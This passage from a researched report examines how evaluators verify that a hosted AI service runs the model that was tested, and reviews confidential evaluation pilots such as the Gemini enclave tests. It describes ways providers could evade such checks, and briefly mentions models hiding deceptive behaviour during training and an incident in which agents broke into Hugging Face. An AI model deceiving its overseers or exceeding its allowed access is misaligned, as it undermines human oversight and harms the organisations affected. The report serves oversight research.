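queries. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, the service cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a proof exposes only 1 per cent of those, so a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3,000 queries. If the developer serves everyone a different model from the tested one, α is 1 and about 300 are enough. At the 388 seconds per proof reported for zkLLM, 300 proofs would keep one GPU busy for about 32 hours, and 3,000 for two weeks. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown of the service itself at about 1 per cent.

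They assume that the provider cheats to save money, so they exclude a provider that would pay to run two models, the committed one to produce the record and another to serve customers. This assumption is reasonable for a reseller cutting costs, but less safe if the score decides whether a regulator lets a product stay on the market.

### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can compare a service's answers with reference answers without any help from the provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked each model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times per passage on average, and counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. If k(x, y) is that count, the distance between reference answers x and service answers y is

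$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two service answers, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 17. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To set the tolerance, the auditor repeatedly compares two sets of reference answers and finds the distance that they exceed by chance 5 per cent of the time.

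At that false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services for Llama models, using a stricter rate of 1 per cent, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the team says it shared nothing with the companies before publication.

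The test is easy to evade. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a service sent 20 per cent of requests to a compressed copy. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those.

Later methods choose their questions more carefully. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. In a trial, it detected all 155 substitutions. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services run by resellers.

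*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell a substituted model from the same model with different settings. With 80 samples, its test flagged 78 per cent of substitutions and only 8 per cent of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model had switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore counts a provider as honest across a range of undocumented settings, but its auditor needs a copy of the model's weights.

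Chauvin and colleagues compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. They use "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens almost tie as the most likely next token. To find them, they send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie. On most services, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also use only the output text. If the service discloses token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a single step of further training from one-token prompts and answers.

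### Fingerprints of activations and token choices

A checker that has the weights can rerun the model on the service's answers, which takes less time than generating them. In TOPLOC, a scheme from 2025, the service records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, and the checker compares them with the activations from its own run. According to *DiFR*, TOPLOC uses a single tolerance for all models, which is too loose to catch small changes such as compression.

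*DiFR* offers two alternatives. The first needs only the text and the random seed, the number from which the service generated its random choices. The seed fixes a random amount g for each possible token, and the service picks the token with the highest sum of its score ℓ and T × g, where T is the temperature. If the service wrote token t but the checker's copy prefers u, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = (\ell_u + T g_u) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

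A gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, while many gaps of 2 or 3 suggest a different model. With the right seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. The second alternative compares compressed activations, which carry information even when the tokens match.

To set the tolerance, the checker runs approved versions on several types of GPU and chooses a limit that at most 1 per cent of honest batches exceed. The checker still has to decide what counts as honest. One common program for running models produced discrepancies as large as those from a mild form of compression, and *DiFR* left it out of the approved set.

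Matching activations show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could also use the genuine model to answer the checker and a cheaper one to answer customers. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses this by requiring the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal features before the provider learns what the checker will ask.

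*TensorCommitments* (2026) requires the service to commit to the state of every layer, then checks some of those layers. It reports detecting 96 per cent of deviations, compared with 83 per cent for TOPLOC, while adding about 1 per cent to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model. It can miss a change that stays within the tolerance or affects only layers it does not check.

### How many queries expose a compressed copy

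Suppose an auditor has the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B and suspects that a service is running a 4-bit copy. The auditor knows the seed and accepts a false alarm in 1 per cent of audits. Converted into approximate detection rates, the results in *DiFR* are:

| Tokens checked | 200-token answers | 4-bit copy caught | Milder compression caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 59% | 8% |
| 300 | 2 | 95% | 18% |
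| 1,000 | 5 | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 15 | nearly 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The milder compression affects only the model's stored record of the conversation. Two answers are enough to detect the 4-bit copy, but checking short pieces of many answers would be safer, because the experiment drew its tokens from many conversations. If only a tenth of requests went to the copy, the average discrepancy would be a tenth as large, and the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many tokens, or about 150 answers.

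Without the weights or the seed, the test by Gao and colleagues needs 250 answers and still misses about a quarter of altered models. An auditor who repeated the benchmark instead would have to ask each version about 250,000 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop in score from 78.17 to 77.84 per cent, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

### Who can run the checks

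| Method | Needs the weights | Needs the provider's help |
|---|---|---|
| Attested deployment | No | Yes, the service must run in enclaves |
| Random proofs | No | Yes, commitments and proofs |
| Comparing answers | Usually not, but needs trusted reference answers | No |
| Border inputs | No, but needs earlier answers | No |
| Token choices (*DiFR*) | Yes | A shared seed, unless the temperature is zero |
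| Activation fingerprints | Yes | Yes, the service must record them |

A customer, journalist or rival can run two of the checks without help. For a proprietary model, however, the reference answers normally come from the developer's service. The comparison can then reveal a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that sells a different model from the one it submitted for testing.

The evaluator can close this gap by collecting reference answers during the confidential test. It could add 250 short prompts to the run, keep the answers, and later send the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary account. The developer would not have seen the prompts, so it couldn't prepare for them. Each set of prompts works only once, because the public service receives it as readable text. Border inputs are less suitable, since the change from the enclave's hardware to the public service's might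 alter the model's answers to them.

If the developer agrees, the evaluator could also reload the committed weights into an enclave, which would check a sample of public answers with *DiFR* and release only a pass or fail. The evaluator could then use the more sensitive test without having a copy of the weights, but nobody has reported trying this on a proprietary service.

### When the scaffolding changes

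Scaffolding is everything around the weights that shapes what the system does, such as the system prompt, the tools, the search index, the filters and the number of attempts at each answer. A new tool could let a model complete a cyberattack that it failed in the test, without changing the hash of its weights.

An attestation can cover some of these parts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a setup that signs the system prompt along with the model and the answer, and Bicakci's proposed system for judging grant applications records the prompt template and the scoring rules. Parts outside the enclave, such as a live search engine, can still change. Business customers also write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so the system an evaluator tested may not be in use anywhere.

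Comparing answers can reveal a change in scaffolding but not its cause or importance. When *DiFR* audited five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, three differed noticeably from the reference. Two of these used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. Developers may change formats and prompts often, and repeating a confidential test each time would be expensive. None of these methods shows which changes are large enough to invalidate the old score.

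## What the pilots with government evaluators did and showed

A 2024 trial between Anthropic and staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, suggests that the cost of repeating a confidential test depends more on people than on computers. OpenMined organised the trial around its PySyft software, using a public model and public test data in place of secret ones. In 2026 Google DeepMind let two evaluators, one of them a government institute, test a commercial model in a similar way with unpublished questions.

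### GPT-2 and five biology questions

In the 2024 trial, Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of ordinary servers running a "Datasite", the part of PySyft that stores an owner's secret files beside mock versions and controls who can use them. The enclave ran on a third machine, rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, that had AMD's SEV-SNP protection and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The three systems had to communicate directly, so staff changed firewall rules to allow the other party's traffic.

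Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation reports. Neither company owned the model or the test, so the model owner and the test owner did not have to trust each other about the state of the enclave.

GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's non-public models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave sent the results only to the researcher who had written the test code. Trask and colleagues wanted to find out how two organisations could jointly approve a computation on each other's secrets, and they don't report how well GPT-2 did.

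The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or 4 per cent. The participants spent the rest of the time writing the code together and approving it.

### Why agreement took longer than computing

The test used five questions and a tiny model, so the computing was bound to be quick, and the 4 per cent figure is weak evidence by itself. But computing might still take the smaller share of the time in a larger test. The standard job, with 1,000 questions, would take less than two minutes in a GPU enclave. Reviewing the code would take about as long as it does for five questions, because the same program handles all of them.

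Review time depends on the amount of code, the number of secrets it handles and how many people can refuse approval. Each side has to read the code that will handle its files, compare the enclave's measurements with the values it expects, and decide whether the permitted output reveals too much. Faster chips don't shorten this review. Participants in the trial also found that the process exposed too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

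Twenty-seven minutes is probably far too low an estimate for a real test. The files were public, the program only ran the model, and the model's architecture was fully visible, so nobody had to argue about what the code might reveal. Everyone whose approval was needed was on the call. Trask and colleagues list the time each organisation needs to collect internal approvals as a measure of the burden, but give no figure. Lawyers and security staff would have had much more to discuss if the model had been secret.

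### The Gemini pilots

The 2026 pilots used real secrets. In July and August, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI's prompts came from the benchmark's reserve set, which no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within its working groups. MLCommons keeps reserves so it can rotate the prompts in use.

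The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX protection and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It contained PySyft, Google's software for running Gemini, and NVIDIA's attestation tools. Google's model server received prompts through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The enclave loaded the weights uncompressed when it started.

Even this short description limits how large the model can be. If all the weights were in the GPU's memory at two bytes each, the model has at most 40 billion of them. Developers may consider such details confidential. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of a weights file or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. A developer and an evaluator should therefore agree before the test on what they will publish about the machine.

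AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff assess them. AILuminate normally uses specialised grading models, so AVERI's assessment is probably not comparable with the benchmark's published grades. Trask and colleagues don't say who graded the Singapore run. OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either pilot.

The public learned very little about Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and the partners published no safety score. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or any measured overhead. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to it for "methodology and findings", but its findings are about the method, not the model's safety.

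AVERI's report to Google could also have disclosed part of the test, because a useful description of the model's failures has to mention their subjects. An evaluator that wants the developer to fix a problem can't avoid such disclosure entirely, but it can limit it by describing the type of failure and illustrating it with new examples.

The run with a government evaluator is the least documented. Trask and colleagues mention Singapore's test in one sentence of the introduction and one of the conclusion, while the section on the experiment covers only AVERI's run. The pilot shows that a national institute was willing to use the system for its own prompts, but other governments can learn little from it about how to grade, report or review such a test.

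### What the Gemini pilots guaranteed

Trask and colleagues say their method provides "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts do not reach the model's owner. But Google's own code inside the enclave had to read the prompts, and the parties could not inspect or allow-list all of that code.

This is probably the most serious of the three weaknesses the team acknowledges. If one of Google's uninspected functions had copied each prompt into an outgoing message, the chip would still have measured the software correctly and the attestation report would still have been genuine, because the leak would have been part of the approved program. AVERI would have had to rely on other restrictions in the enclave to block the message.

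The other two weaknesses were that outsiders could not reproduce the system builds and that attestation went through Google's own services. An evaluator that did not trust Google therefore had no independent way to check what was running.

Measured against the four properties of a confidential score, the pilots achieved the following:

| Property | In the Gemini pilots |
|---|---|
| Test secrecy | Good protection against accidents and curious employees; weak against Google as a company |
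| Weight secrecy | Strong: the weights stayed in Google's own cloud and the evaluators could not see them |
| Correct computation | AVERI assessed the outputs itself, but outsiders have no published score to check |
| Model identity | Google supplied the weights, and the technical report gives no hash or commitment linking them to the public service |

Protection against accidents is still a considerable improvement on an ordinary interface, because a leak would have required either a serious software fault or someone at Google planning it.

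Even if Google published a hash, it would take more work to show that the pilot tested the same model that customers use. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says that Google trained the model on TPUs, its own AI chips, whereas the pilot used an NVIDIA GPU. If customers' requests also run on TPUs, the tested copy used different hardware and probably different low-level code. The answers should be very similar, but the technical report doesn't describe a comparison, which the team could have made by running the same public prompts on both systems.

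### MedPerf and the claim of a first

Isaac and colleagues call the project the "world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". OpenMined's broader claim, that one side had to risk exposing its secret in every earlier AI evaluation, is wrong. In 2021, for example, Soin and colleagues tested a chest X-ray model while hiding its weights from the owners of the images and the images from the owners of the model.

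Medical researchers have also used enclaves for this. MLCommons runs MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on patient data that never leaves the hospital. Sending the model to the data protects the patients, but the hospital gets a copy of the model. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has more recently evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google system that the Gemini pilots used. This also protects the model. Two of the people behind this work, Alexandros Karargyris of MLCommons and Rene Kolga of Google, also co-wrote the technical report.

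The technical report makes a narrower, more careful claim. Trask and colleagues believe they were the first to use the technology to protect one organisation's "frontier-class" proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark from each other. Neither the X-ray test nor MedPerf contradicts this. But "frontier-class" is a generous description of a model that Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest in its family and had been selling for a year. Its theft would have harmed Google much less than the theft of a leading unreleased model.

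The pilots show that Google's lawyers, security staff and engineers were willing to put a real product into the system, and that two outside organisations were willing to bring unpublished prompts. The 2024 trial could not show either. It is still unclear whether a developer would accept the same arrangement for its most valuable model on a rival company's cloud.

Most of the published evidence comes from participants. Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. Google was one of OpenMined's early funders, although OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with the multi-year support that took the work from prototype to deployment. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AVERI, Google and Google DeepMind among the many collaborators in its risk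 working group. The authors are open about the system's weaknesses, and these connections don't make the account false, but an outside specialist has more reason to look for weaknesses that the participants missed.

### What the procedure costs

Trask and colleagues conclude from the 2024 trial that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. They don't report how many hours the Gemini pilots took, a figure that would be more useful to an evaluator planning its own test.

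If six people had joined the 2024 call, the 27 minutes of agreement would have taken about 2.7 hours of their combined time. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is roughly $270, or 900 times the 30 cents it costs to run the standard job in an enclave. A serious security review costs far more. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a larger and different system. At the same rate and eight hours a day, a review of that size would cost $80,000.

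The parties wouldn't need to pay for all of this for every test. They could spread the cost of one review of the enclave's software over many tests, which would come to $4,000 per test for 20 tests. They could also use a standard evaluation program whose hash everyone already knows. A second test of the same model would then need approval only for what had changed. The developer could submit new weights without another code review, as long as the inference code stayed the same and the parties had agreed on how to identify each version.

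Quick repeat approvals would matter for a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model during training, because deceptive behaviour might appear partway through and be hidden by the end. If each of 20 versions needed a new approval that took as long as the one in 2024, the participants would spend nine hours on calls. Approving the code once and making a separate commitment for each set of weights would save most of that time.

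Apollo's proposal would also raise a confidentiality problem that the Gemini pilots avoided. Its evaluators would need large amounts of the models' raw reasoning, which could reveal a developer's methods. Apollo suggests keeping this material on the developer's machines and limiting how fast data can leave them. An evaluator with secret prompts would also need an enclave.

A browser can display a lock icon because browser makers have already decided which certificate issuers to trust. Confidential tests lack a similar list of approved enclave software, and somebody would have to maintain one. The list would save each evaluator from reading thousands of lines of code, but every evaluator would then depend on whoever maintained it.

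Connecting two organisations' computers also takes work. OpenMined lists practical problems including opening new holes in firewalls, coordinating with partners who update their software at different times, and handling conflicting demands about whom to trust. An evaluator that tests models from five developers could face a different combination of these problems with each one.

### A much larger model, examined from the inside

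In June 2026, two months before Google's announcement, McCann-Sayles and Verma described a different kind of test in a post. Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, had examined GLM-5.1, an openly published model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Tinfoil, which sells such enclaves, provided the platform and published the post.

Pour Demain's design gives an auditor limited access to the model's internals. The auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the answers change, trace which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and calculate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Access rules and monitoring restrict what leaves the enclave. These controls are essential because an auditor with enough recorded activations could calculate the weights.

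The test used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It attaches small programs, called hooks, that copy activations as each layer runs. The hooks don't run when serving software replays recorded instructions, so the auditor has to turn the recording off, which slows the exchange between processor and GPU.

| Set-up | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
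| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The times apparently come from another model, because the post gives separate percentages for GLM-5.1 (6.7 per cent with recording on and 33.4 per cent with vllm-lens). For both models, most of the extra overhead comes from turning off the recording, and the hooks add at most a few percentage points.

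These percentages don't include the larger slowdown from the inspection tool itself. Even without an enclave, the inspection took 3.5 times as long as the fastest set-up, and with one it took 4.9 times as long. An auditor would therefore gain more from improving the tool than from faster encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers that the auditor wants to examine, but they leave this for future work.

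The trial shows that an auditor can inspect the internals of a very large model in an enclave at a tolerable speed. The model was much larger than the one in the Gemini pilots, which fitted on one GPU. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had to decide whether to trust the controls with secret weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma also have a commercial interest in the result. Their detailed timings are still useful because other teams can repeat the measurements on the same model.

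### The American research agreement

The US government has begun to study the same approach. In March 2026 OpenMined signed a research agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential for reasons such as intellectual property, data protection and national security.

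CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The agreement is a research contract and doesn't oblige any developer to have its models tested. NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards and best practices. NIST's example is measuring how much AI raises productivity at work rather than how dangerous a model is. The notice names no developer, benchmark or deadline.

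The agreement gives NIST an alternative to its AITE programme, in which NIST holds both the test data and the models. Developers that would not give NIST their weights might accept an enclave. NIST could also run the same test on the same open model using both methods, then compare the scores, the staff time and the number of people who had access to each secret.

CAISSI already has a benchmark that would suit such a trial. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the centre under a similar agreement. Its 600 questions cover chemistry work with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

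Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models. The article doesn't explain how Scale protected them while testing 30 models. If Scale tested the proprietary models through their developers' ordinary interfaces, those developers have already received the questions as readable text. A double-blind run would avoid this, and the computing for 600 questions would cost very little.

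### Audit rules and who pays

New rules may increase the demand for confidential tests, although those adopted so far don't require double-blind ones. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary, starting in January 2028. But an auditor could largely carry out these compliance audits by examining documents and interviewing staff.

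The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant because it requires developers that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of the pilot, thinks such rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. A regulator could accept an enclave test as one way to provide adequate access, but making one compulsory would be premature while the published pilots still rely on the developer's own attestation service.

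The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR also reports that without uniform rules, outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

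An enclave only enforces what the parties have agreed, so it doesn't correct this imbalance. In August 2026, three researchers published an independent review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the scope agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose during training. A developer could set similar limits on a double-blind test by refusing to approve questions on certain subjects or a version of the model without safety filters.

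Funding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, says it took no payment for the Gemini test. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models, including Google DeepMind's. For larger-scale audits, Brundage has suggested a common fund that the industry pays into, or a rule that lets audited companies pay for an auditor but not choose it.

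Organizations other than AVERI will probably have to carry out most of those audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that wants to run first pilots and does not see itself as the standing auditor. Accounting firms, specialist companies or government institutes could do this work, but each would need staff who can both review enclave code and judge a model's answers.
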